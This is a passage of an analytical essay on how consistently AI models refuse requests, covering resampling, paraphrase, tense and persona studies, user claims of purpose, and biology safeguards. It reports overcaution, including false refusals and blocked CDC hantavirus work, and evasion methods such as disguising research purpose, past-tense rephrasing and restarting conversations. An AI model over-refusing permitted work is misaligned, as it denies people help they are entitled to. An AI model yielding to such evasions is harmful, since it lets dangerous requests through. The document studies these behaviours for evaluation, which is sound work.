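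Even before people learn that it works, an unchecked claim can justify only a small change. In this example owners are about 4.2 times as likely as intruders to make the claim, so it divides the odds of misuse by 4.2. This is enough to reverse the right answer if helping everyone would do somewhat more harm than good (1.6 times as much, with the gun safe), but it doesn't justify helping with the virus question above, where the harm was ten times the benefit. If a model holds firm values, an unchecked claim about purpose or profession should therefore change its answer mainly in borderline cases. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen and then helps because the user says they are a virologist is giving the claim far too much weight, even though the claim is relevant.

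A stated bad purpose deserves more weight than a stated good one, because hardly anyone apart from testers and people making jokes gains by falsely announcing a plan to hurt somebody. OpenAI's rule has the same asymmetry. If an experimenter finds that adding a bad purpose changes a model's answers more than adding a good one does, the model is not necessarily just reacting to alarming words.

OpenAI wants the model to guard against users who lie about themselves in some cases, and accepts the risk in others. When a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, OpenAI wants only general arguments. If the model tailored them to him, a campaigner could get around the ban on targeted persuasion by posing as the voter he hoped to sway. But when someone who claims to run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for,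 OpenAI wants the model to list them, without detailed instructions. OpenAI concedes that this is "not ideal", since a thief could ask the same thing, but the stakes are low enough to tolerate some lying. It treats the deception as misuse by the user, who may lose their account.

The stakes are much higher in biology, where people do lie. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which users had got round its controls. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, quotes the company as saying that they had tried "to obfuscate the purpose of their research to evade our safeguards". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that one scientist wanted to engineer mutations that would make a virus more harmful as it repeatedly infected live animals. Such research can be legitimate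 and can lead to vaccines. Anthropic was worried partly because it could tell that the work was meant for a military research institute, but it didn't know whether anyone intended to make a weapon. A model reading one message can hardly be expected to determine the purpose when a company investigating whole accounts couldn't.

One remedy is to make the evidence harder to fake. Applicants for one of Anthropic's research plans must be principal investigators, or the equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit institution, and Anthropic verifies this before they can add the other researchers in their lab. A separate programme gives verified life scientists access to some Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. A verified profession can justify a different answer even when two messages are identical.

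### Testing whether models notice the difference

Paraphrase experiments, covered in "The same request in other words", test for answers that change when they should stay the same. Matched requests can reveal the opposite failure, in which the answer stays the same even though the request has changed in a way that matters.

The early standard was XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe prompts contain a word that sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright. These false refusals looked very much like reactions to a surface cue. XSTest is now mainly of historical interest, because its prompts are short and have been public for years, so newer models may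 well have been trained on them.

*RefusalBench* (2026) applies the idea to professional biology, testing 19 models from three jurisdictions. Its prompts come in groups of three that describe the same research task in the same way and differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk class. The harmless targets come from a public database of targets for human medicines, and the pathogen-linked ones from a database of proteins. If a model's answers differ within a group, incidental differences in phrasing can't be the reason.

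This can distinguish models that have the same overall refusal rate. Two models might each refuse a third of the prompts, but one refuses the most hazardous request in every group and helps with the other two, while the other refuses one request from each group at random. Only the first model's refusals depend on the hazard. *RefusalBench* states in its subtitle that refusal rates misrank models on such prompts. AI companies advertise falling rates of false refusal, but the paper notes that, for scientific work, these claims have had no shared evidence behind them.

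A good result on such a test could still mean either that the model understood the risk or that it refuses whenever a listed virus is named, because changing the target also changes the name. XSTest would detect that habit, since it keeps the alarming word and removes the danger. Showing that the model was weighing the hazard itself would require both kinds of test, on the same model and in the same field. Neither kind can show where the line between answering and refusing should be, and *RefusalBench* treats it as an open question whether cautious filters in biology mostly prevent harm or mostly obstruct legitimate research.

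### The hantavirus refusals

In 2026 Claude's restrictions reportedly obstructed clearly legitimate biology work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, states that the restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article covers the episode in one sentence and does not give its date, the version of Claude or the content of the requests.

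The outbreak was probably the one on the cruise ship *Hondius*, which Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026) covered that May. It is unclear how the researchers were using Claude. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reported that the CDC's parent department had begun cutting off its employees' access earlier in the year, after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It is also unclear whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the request. The episode is therefore weak evidence about Claude's values, but it does show the harm that a policy towards all senders can do.

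During an outbreak, clinicians, journalists and frightened passengers ask about the virus, as well as the usual specialists. The share of askers who intend misuse presumably falls, so a model that should have refused a question in March could be right to answer the same question, word for word, in May. But if the possible damage is large enough, the model should still refuse even when that share falls a lot.

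Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows that a company may knowingly block honest people. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The classifier had a safety margin that blocked requests that were "very likely benign", because misuse could be catastrophic and skilled bad actors can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Much legitimate research also looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin, which cut biology blocks by about 85% in its tests.

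A user who repeated a blocked question after that update might have got an answer from Fable 5 even though the question, the user and the model were the same, because Anthropic had changed which questions a separate program blocked. Even before the update, a blocked question went to Opus 5, which could answer it. This needn't be a contradiction, because Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and that Opus 5 could not help as much. So *d* was larger for Fable 5 than for Opus 5, and the right answer to the same person could differ between them.

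### What a reset takes away

A new conversation can hide relevant evidence from a model. Suppose a user says they want to read a colleague's private papers and asks how to open the colleague's filing cabinet. The model refuses. The user then starts a new conversation, asks only how to open a filing cabinet without the key, and gets the steps. The user's plan hasn't changed, but most people who send the second message are honest, so answering it is a sensible policy. Someone who had read both conversations would be right to object to the second reply, but the model had access only to the second conversation.

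Premise 2 could therefore refer to what has changed in the world or what has changed in the context. Only the context reading can provide a fair test of the model's values, since the model can't respond to evidence it no longer has. Within a conversation, the model should respond to earlier evidence, and OpenAI tells its models to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant when they can't tell whether the user has changed the subject. But a confession can also drop out of the model's context in a long conversation without anybody trying to hide it, and ChatGPT users may not know which parts the model can still see.

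In other cases the reset removes only the model's own refusal. A refusal contains no new evidence about the user, and OpenAI gives a model's earlier messages no authority over how it should interpret its principles. If the user then resends the same request word for word, the likely senders and the possible uses of the reply are unchanged, so a model with a stable value should refuse about as often as it did the first time. Removing a long run of failed attempts is different, because the user's persistence may show what they want.

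## The same words in a fresh context

If the owner of the filing cabinet had pasted the first message unchanged into a new conversation, normally only the random sampling of the reply would have differed. The share of refusals that disappear when a message is repeated this way is the baseline for every other way of asking again.

Repeating a message sometimes changes the answer in ordinary use. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched logs of real conversations with 15 models and found hundreds of pairs of nearly identical opening messages, some of them exact duplicates, where the same model had refused one and answered the other. Kireyev used these pairs as a natural experiment to test whether refusals drive users away. But logs can't show how often a given refusal would reverse, because hardly anyone sends the same message many times.

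### Twenty draws from each request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent each of 876 requests to four small models, twenty times per model: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 12B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and Larsen added no text designed to get past a refusal. The twenty runs used four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), with five random seeds at each. A seed is a number that starts the random draw, so changing it gives a new draw from the same context. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

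Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's 20 responses that received the commonest label:

index = max(refusals, partial, full) / 20

One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if the index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree. The index measures only agreement, so a model would score 1 whether it complied all 20 times or refused all 20 times.

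The table gives the percentage of requests that flipped, meaning at least one response got a different label from the others, and the percentage that were unstable. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the responses.

| Model | Flipped, all 20 responses | Flipped, 5 at temperature 0 | Flipped, 5 at temperature 1 | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 9.2 | 22.8 | 12.0 |
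| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 5.1 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 11.8 |

The 18–28% in the first column sounds worse than it is, because a single odd response in 20 counts as a flip. If a model refuses a request 98% of the time, it has a 33% chance of flipping at least once in 20 draws (1 − 0.98^20) and a 10% chance in five. The first column also reflects more than chance, because changing the temperature changes the probability of refusal. The temperature 1 column is closer to what a user would see when resending a message.

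### Where the models wavered

Between 72% and 82% of the requests never flipped, depending on the model. That is hard to reconcile with a model having no stance, since such a model should flip on every request.

The flips were concentrated in certain topics. Requests for copyrighted text had an average index of 0.568, and 89% of them were unstable. The average was 0.822 for misinformation, 0.862 for hacking and 0.990 for self-harm, where no request was unstable. People disagree far more about how harmful it is to reproduce a song lyric than about how harmful it is to encourage self-harm. Of the four explanations of a flip, a borderline judgement best fits this pattern.

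The temperature results mostly support the same conclusion. When refusing and complying have nearly equal scores, a higher temperature makes the less likely one occur more often. Llama's flips rose with temperature, from 5% of requests to 24%. Qwen 3 fits less well, since its flip rate hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.

The topic figures are rough, though. Larsen sorted the requests by searching for keywords, and only 15 of them fell under self-harm. The figures also imply about 132 unstable requests in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but Larsen's main analysis of Llama found only about 125 among all 876, possibly because some requests counted under two topics. The copyright results are also hard to interpret, because a small model may not have memorized the text it is asked for. A reply with half the lyrics could be a partial refusal or all the model can reproduce,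 and both might count as partial compliance.

Larsen also found that the requests a model complied with more often were less stable, and takes this as a sign that models are inconsistent on borderline cases. Some of that correlation follows from how the index is calculated. When a model refuses nearly everything, its most stable requests are the ones it always refuses, and any compliance lowers the index.

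Surface cues could still have influenced the models' responses. A simple statistical model could partly predict which requests would be unstable, using features such as word length and the number of alarming words. It scored 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Requests containing words like "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others, which could mean that the models recognised obvious harm or that they reacted to the words themselves. Resampling doesn't change the words, so it can't show which explanation is right.

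### Flips that come from the judge

A flip is a change in the judge's label, which can happen even if the model's behaviour stays the same. For the 8B model, 27% of requests flipped when Claude was the judge and 32% when Llama 3.1 70B was.

The two judges both labelled about 35,000 responses and agreed on 89% of them. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most responses were refusals and two judges who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

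κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The most common disagreement was over replies that the Llama judge labeled refusals and Claude labeled partial compliance.

Partial compliance accounts for many of the flips. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped when refusal, partial compliance and full compliance were separate labels. If partial answers count as compliance, 17.8% flipped, and if they count as refusals, 11.4% did. So for more than half of the requests that flipped, the model varied only between refusing and partially complying, and a judge could easily put the same hedged reply in either class.

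Larsen also recalculated the results using only responses that both judges had labelled the same way. For the two models they had both judged, the share of requests with flips fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing the difference to judge error, because judges disagree most about borderline replies, which are the kind an inconsistent model would produce.

A cleaner test for judge noise uses the requests that got exactly the same text all five times at temperature 0, since any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Claude gave such replies mixed labels for 1 of 643 Llama requests but for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 requests. So at least 9 of the 81 requests that Qwen 2.5 appeared to flip at temperature 0 flipped only because of the judge. The true number may well be higher, because the test can't detect judge errors where the texts differed. Larsen had left Claude's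 temperature at its default of 1, which probably added to the noise.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so five runs of the same request should give the same text. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%.

The likely cause is rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process many requests in a batch, and the batch's make-up affects the order in which the model's sums are done. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) attributes the variation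 in its own results to this. With temperature-0 decoding, only 12–58% of responses repeated exactly from run to run, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0–4.3% of cases.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a still lower rate of real changes, about 0.16% of cases after correction for scoring errors. Kadadekar ran the same prompts on three models of 1–3 billion parameters under different batch conditions and reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand. Only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The others came from the automatic scoring, for instance when a model had phrased a refusal differently. Kadadekar then reran 55 suspect cases. Standard software reproduced a change of label in 22 of them, and software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch reproduced none, which is good evidence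 for the rounding explanation.

Larsen found a far higher flip rate at temperature 0, 5–12%, but counted any difference among five runs, used three labels and had a noisier judge. Even if all of those flips were real, they would mostly show that a few requests are very close to the model's threshold, where a small rounding error can change the result.

### Newer and larger models

Larsen's models were small, and Larsen doesn't claim that larger ones would behave the same way. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) tested four much stronger models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The requests were for dishonest debating tactics, such as attacking an opponent personally instead of answering a claim. Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 ways of asking to make 1,200 prompts, and gave each prompt to each model five times at temperature 1.

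GPT-5.5 was consistent on most prompts, even though its overall refusal rate of 53% allowed for much more variation. It never refused 44.1% of the prompts, always refused 48.4%, and refused the other 7.5% only some of the time. For two randomly drawn responses to the same prompt, the chance that exactly one is a refusal is about 3.4%.

Five responses are too few to estimate the refusal probability precisely for any one prompt, but the overall pattern can indicate what is typical of the group. If the model had typically refused the second group of prompts with a probability of 0.9, there should have been about 56 prompts with four refusals for every 100 with five. There were about 8, which would fit a typical probability of around 0.98.

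DeepSeek never refused 98.4% of the prompts, and Grok never refused 99.8%. Because the two models hardly refused anything, we can learn little from these figures about how stable refusals are. Claude Opus 4.7 always refused 39.6% of the prompts and refused 47.3% of the time overall. The remaining refusals must have come from prompts that it refused at most four times out of five, so at least about a tenth of the prompts had mixed results.

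With the same number of draws and the same temperature, Larsen's models flipped on 13–24% of requests. GPT-5.5 looks more stable, but it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the model. Kanke's judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on refusal and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.97), and Kanke's requests were about debating tricks rather than weapons or copyright.

Requests near the threshold are a harder test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took harmless or merely controversial prompts that a model had refused once and sent each four more times in fresh conversations at the provider's default settings. A verdict counted only if two judges agreed on it. The share of prompts with mixed results was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other three models fell between 9% and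 11%.

So most of these refusals were stable, even though many were presumably mistakes. But the figures leave out any prompt that the model refused once and then answered all four times, which should surely count as a reversal. They also depend heavily on how the replies that the judges disagreed about are counted. Under other reasonable counting rules, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%. Jordan advises against using the numbers to rank the models.

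Jordan counted only refusals that the model wrote. For Claude Opus 5, this excluded 794 prompts that a separate classifier had stopped, slightly more than the 790 that the model itself refused.

### How many samples are enough

A single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three responses and 97.8% with ten. A single response matched the majority at its own temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

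This advice is reasonable for finding the most common verdict. But if the product runs at temperature 1, testing at 0 to reduce the number of samples would be a mistake, because the model might refuse a request at 0 that it answers four times in ten at 1.

Estimating the probability itself takes more samples. A model that refuses five times out of five could still comply up to 45% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. With twenty refusals out of twenty, that limit falls to 14%, and with a hundred out of a hundred, to 3%. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled about 90 prompts up to 100 times each on four models, and found that estimates of the failure rate gained little precision after 20–50 samples per prompt. That many samples are enough to detect failures that happen one time in ten, but not those that happen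 one time in a thousand, which can still matter when millions of people use a model.

The definition of failure also matters in Broadwater's study, which counted incoherent replies as failures. At temperature 0, 6.1% of replies from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B were incoherent. Someone interested in whether the model holds to its refusals would want to exclude these.

Repeated samples are often a poor use of money for comparing average refusal rates, because flips in one direction tend to cancel flips in the other. In Jordan's main experiment, which had 60 requests, increasing the number of responses per request from one to ten narrowed the margin of error on the main result for Claude Opus 5 from 12.9 percentage points to 8.6. With ten responses per request, increasing the number of requests from 10 to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7. The requests differed from one another much more than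 repeated responses to the same request did.

That may be why sampling each prompt once has been good enough for most benchmarks. A benchmark score can be accurate even when the individual verdicts behind it are unreliable. But anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from a single refusal that vanished needs to sample many responses in that one context.

### Steady answers and good reasons

Resampling changes nothing that the decision could depend on, so five identical verdicts out of five from GPT-5.5 don't show how it reached them. A model that refused every message containing the word "lock" would look just as consistent as one that weighed the owner's interests against a burglar's.

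Kanke's results show that GPT-5.5's steady answers depended on which of the 15 ways of asking was used. When asked plainly for whataboutism (answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), the model refused 3.5% of the time. It refused every time if the message began "I'm running a political campaign", and never if the message asked for an example to help debate students recognise manipulation. The claim itself hardly mattered. Averaged over all the models and ways of asking, refusal rates for the 80 claims ranged only from 19% to 30%, though the claims included plain facts, contested opinions and obvious falsehoods.

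Kanke concludes that refusals follow surface features of the request. That seems too hasty for the campaign and the debate class, since a model that cares about manipulation should probably treat those purposes differently. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-5.5 refused 89.5% of the time when asked for a personal attack on a fictional opponent. When asked to choose between a personal attack and two other dishonest tactics against the same opponent, it refused 1.3% of the time and chose the personal attack roughly as often as each of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 refused plain requests for whataboutism 14.8% of the time, and refused slightly less often (9.0%) when the user said they wanted to manipulate someone.

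Some steady refusals may not involve much judgement. In *RefusalBench*, which compared matched biology requests at different levels of risk, 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models use a few standard refusal templates rather than reasoning about each case. A standard text could still follow a careful decision, but Anthropic's models also had trouble telling the cases apart. *RefusalBench* measures this with Youden's J, the share of hazardous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refused everything would be perfectly steady and would score 0. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting hazardous requests. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

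## The same request in other words

Sending the same text again leaves in place every word that might have caused a refusal. To find out whether the words matter, experimenters have to change them while holding chance down and keeping the request the same. Chance is the easier of the two to control, because at temperature 0 the verdict on whether a model has refused rarely changes between runs. Keeping the request the same is harder, and several of the best-known results depend on how well the researchers managed it. (Random misspellings and capitals are a separate matter, which "Thousands of attempts" covers.)

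### Five versions of 2,000 prompts

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tests whether models refuse one wording of a harmless request and accept another. The researchers drew 2,000 "seed" prompts at random from three existing collections of prompts that sound risky but are harmless, and generated five new versions of each. Some versions swapped single words, while others changed the level of formality, made the keywords milder or harsher, or recast the whole sentence.

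Each version then had to pass three automatic checks. A small language model converted the seed and the new version into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the similarity between the lists had to be at least 0.60 out of a maximum of 1. The overlap in characters had to be at most 0.90, which removed purely cosmetic edits. Finally, a combined score from three safety classifiers had to fall between 0.30 and 0.70, which excluded prompts that looked plainly safe or plainly harmful. About 10,700 prompts remained, including the seeds, and they form a collection called ParaGuard.

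Anonto and colleagues wrapped every prompt in the same set of safety instructions and sent it to nine models at temperature 0. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't". The last column of the table uses their confusion index, explained below.

| Model | False refusals (%) | Refusals with a high confusion index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2 | 50.1 |
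| Llama 2 7B | 59.1 | 47.9 |
| o3 | 8.2 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9 | 2.5 |

### The confusion index

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model treats similar prompts alike. For each refused prompt *r*, Anonto and colleagues therefore found the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning, and measured how differently the model processed them:

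CI(r) = (1/5) × Σ_a [0.4 × drift(a, r) + 0.1 × shift(a, r) + 0.5 × contrast(a, r)]

The sum runs over the five accepted neighbours *a*. Drift is the average difference in meaning between matched tokens of the two prompts. Shift is the average difference in the probability the model assigns to each token. Contrast is the difference in how improbable the two prompts are as a whole under the model. An index of 0.75 or more counts as high.

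A model that refuses more often isn't always less consistent by this measure. Qwen 3 8B refused more than twice as often as Qwen 2.5 7B, but a smaller share of its refusals had a high index. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the same refusal rate but were at nearly opposite ends of the range for confusion.

The index is a doubtful measure of contradiction, although strictness and inconsistency are surely different. If a model accepted a prompt almost identical to one it had refused, all three terms would be close to 0, even though this would be the clearest kind of contradiction. In practice, the index for Mistral 7B was only loosely related to how close the neighbours were in meaning. The neighbours can also come from any seed, so the index may compare a refused question about picking locks with accepted questions about fitting locks.

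The cut-off also exaggerates the differences between models. Mistral 7B's average index was 0.737 and Qwen 3 8B's was 0.670, a gap of 10%. The gap in the last column is a hundredfold because many of Mistral's scores were close to 0.75 and almost all of Qwen's were below it.

Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B's refusals were more coherent when the prompt looked risky. In one risky-looking group, 28% of refusals had a high index, compared with around 60% in groups of safe paraphrases. However, the safe paraphrases also shared more characters with their seeds. Among versions that were close in meaning but shared few characters, the figure was 28% for high-risk prompts and 27% for low-risk ones. Overlap in spelling therefore seems to explain the gap better than risk does, though this is uncertain because each of these four groups had only about 11 to 32 refusals.

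A more informative measure would be the share of seeds for which a model refused some versions and accepted others. According to the published totals, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 204 prompts, so at most about a tenth of the 2,000 seeds can have had mixed results. Llama 2 13B refused 6,670, too many for the total to set a useful limit.

The keyword labels are another weakness because they count a helpful reply as a refusal if it contains "can't", and a polite evasion as help if it contains none of the phrases. The second error is more likely with newer models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method called safe completion. If a model left out the dangerous part of an answer without apologising, a keyword count would label the reply fully compliant.

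Llama 2, which had by far the highest refusal rates, dates from 2023, and the newest models in the table date from spring 2025. The six models Jordan tested in August 2026 refused very few of the harmless but risky-sounding prompts in the older collections. The 62% is therefore best read as describing an early and unusually cautious model.

### Paraphrases that ask for something else

A similarity of 0.60 is a loose requirement. "How do I open a filing cabinet without the key?" and "How do I break into a filing cabinet?" would probably meet it, though only the second suggests that the cabinet belongs to someone else. ParaGuard deliberately makes keywords harsher, which can easily produce pairs like this.

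Models can treat two requests on the same topic very differently if the requests ask for different things. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused in some conversations and answered in others. Each asked for something usable, such as instructions or a script, and Jordan rewrote it to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions in all four fresh conversations, whereas about 29 would be expected if the rewriting had made no difference. Jordan treats the new versions as different requests, but a filter based on topic similarity might well accept them as paraphrases.

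Writing the versions more carefully doesn't guarantee that they are equivalent. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests how models react when a user disputes their answer, using five wordings of each kind of pushback. The models appeared to abandon their answers 0.9% of the time under one wording and 25–30% of the time under three others, which had dropped an explicit request to reconsider. One wording claimed that the model's friends disagreed with it. Some models replied that they had no friends, and the first round of grading counted this as abandoning the answer. A second round reclassified 50–99% of the apparent cases of abandonment, depending on the model.

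*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports the starkest difference. The model never refused when a prompt asked for a list of local providers, whatever the service, but it refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes when the prompt asked for advice or for someone to trust. That is a huge effect if these are the same request, but vouching for a nursing home is a bigger commitment than listing some, and a careful person might agree to list them but decline to vouch for one.

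### Model, task, persona and wording

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared wording with three other possible causes of false refusals. They gave 16 open models three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating a text's politeness, and rating how offensive it is. The prompts asked how one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a physically disabled person, would label the text. Three phrasings and three answer formats combined to make nine versions of the prompt. One format let the model answer freely, another asked for the label only, and the third also insisted that it pick an option.

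Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers drew ten combinations of persona and prompt at random for each text. This gave about 127,000 prompts per model, all run at temperature 0. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

They then calculated how much the refusal rate changes, on average, once one factor is known. For example, the rate averaged about 7% over all three tasks, but it was 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for the logical task. By this measure, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and then the wording.

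This ranking partly reflects what the researchers chose to vary. On offensiveness, the models ranged from Llama 2 13B, which refused 87.4% of the time, to Qwen 2.5 32B, which never refused. The three phrasings differed by only a few words. A narrower range of models or more varied phrasings might have changed the order.

The ranking also averages over models, which hides some large effects. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of the offensiveness prompts overall, but 39.7% of those that let it answer freely. Those prompts were about a third of the total, so nearly all its refusals must have come from that format. The same is true of Qwen 1.5 32B, at 17.3% and 52.0%. Llama 2 13B seems to have refused less often when it could answer freely (74.3%) than it did overall. Opposite effects like these partly cancel in the average.

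Changing the format may also change the request, because a bare label commits the model to less than an explanation does. Format still matters for safety testing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction and concluded that its multiple-choice scores mostly measure what a model knows, because having to choose a letter makes the model less likely to refuse.

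Adding a persona changes the request too, since it asks the model to speak for a group. Without a persona, Qwen 1.5 32B refused none of the offensiveness prompts. The models' refusals also varied by group, which is harder to defend than a general reluctance to speak for other people. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% when the persona was a Black person and 4.2% when it was an able-bodied person.

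### Moral verdicts under rewording

Newer models seem steadier, at least in their moral judgements. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, April 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 3.5, each with its step-by-step reasoning turned up and turned down or off. The test included ten pairs of scenarios, each pair describing one dilemma in two wordings. Every model in every mode gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, for a total of 94 matches in 100 comparisons.

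Madur had expected wording to matter more and counts this as evidence against that expectation. Ten pairs are very few, though. A model that changes its verdict on 30% of such pairs would still have about a 15% chance of giving matching verdicts on nine or ten of them. The other combinations add little certainty, because they used the same ten pairs. Madur also warns that many scenarios in the wider test are classics of moral philosophy, so the models may have memorised the usual answers. Some of the six mismatches could be due to chance, since verdicts varied between repeated runs of the same scenario in up to 7% of cases.

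van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on slightly older models. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B gave verdicts on the original posts and on edited versions. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that the underlying conflict was intact in all of them.

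Small edits, such as cutting a sentence or changing the weather in a post, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of this effect to chance, because the models also gave inconsistent verdicts across three runs on 8.3% of the unedited posts. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, since three runs are more likely to disagree than one new run is to differ from their majority. If only chance was at work and there were two competing verdicts, the new run would differ on between a third and two-thirds as many posts, or about 3–6%. The edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own. This effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, where the edits altered 7.3% of verdicts and chance should have altered less than 3%.

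Retelling the whole story changed 24.3% of verdicts, which chance can't explain. A third-person version changed 27.3%, and a new first-person version without the forum's jargon changed 21.3%, even though the original posts were already in the first person. The narrator's point of view, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give as the explanation, thus seems to account for only about six points. The rest presumably came from removing the signs that this was a post on that forum, where most verdicts favour the narrator, or from the retelling itself.

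Changing the instructions had effects of a similar size. On unedited posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the model had to explain itself first. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the standing instructions changed 22.5%.

As with resampling, the changes were concentrated in close cases. Across all edits, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other person was at fault. Edits were also most likely to change a model's verdict on posts where its verdict varied across repeated runs.

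### Grammatical tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) showed that leading models at the time, though trained to refuse harmful requests, often complied when the requests were rephrased in the past tense. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse these past-tense requests could fix the problem, but the lightest training that eliminated it completely also raised false refusals on borderline harmless prompts from 3% to 22%.

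*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (December 2025) reported that the tense of a request still affected whether newer models, including GPT-5.1, refused it. Models may be responding partly to the content of the request, because a question about what people used to do is on its face a question about history. But if the reply would be just as useful to someone planning harm, the tense shouldn't decide whether the model refuses.

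*Mood Matters* (2026) looks at grammar more widely. It rewrites 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related subjects in seven ways, varying the tense, the voice and whether the sentence is a command or a question. Including the harmless requests is an improvement because it shows whether a sentence form has shifted the model's threshold for refusing, which lowers refusals of both kinds of request, or made the model worse at telling them apart, which lowers refusals only of the harmful ones.

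### Changing one word

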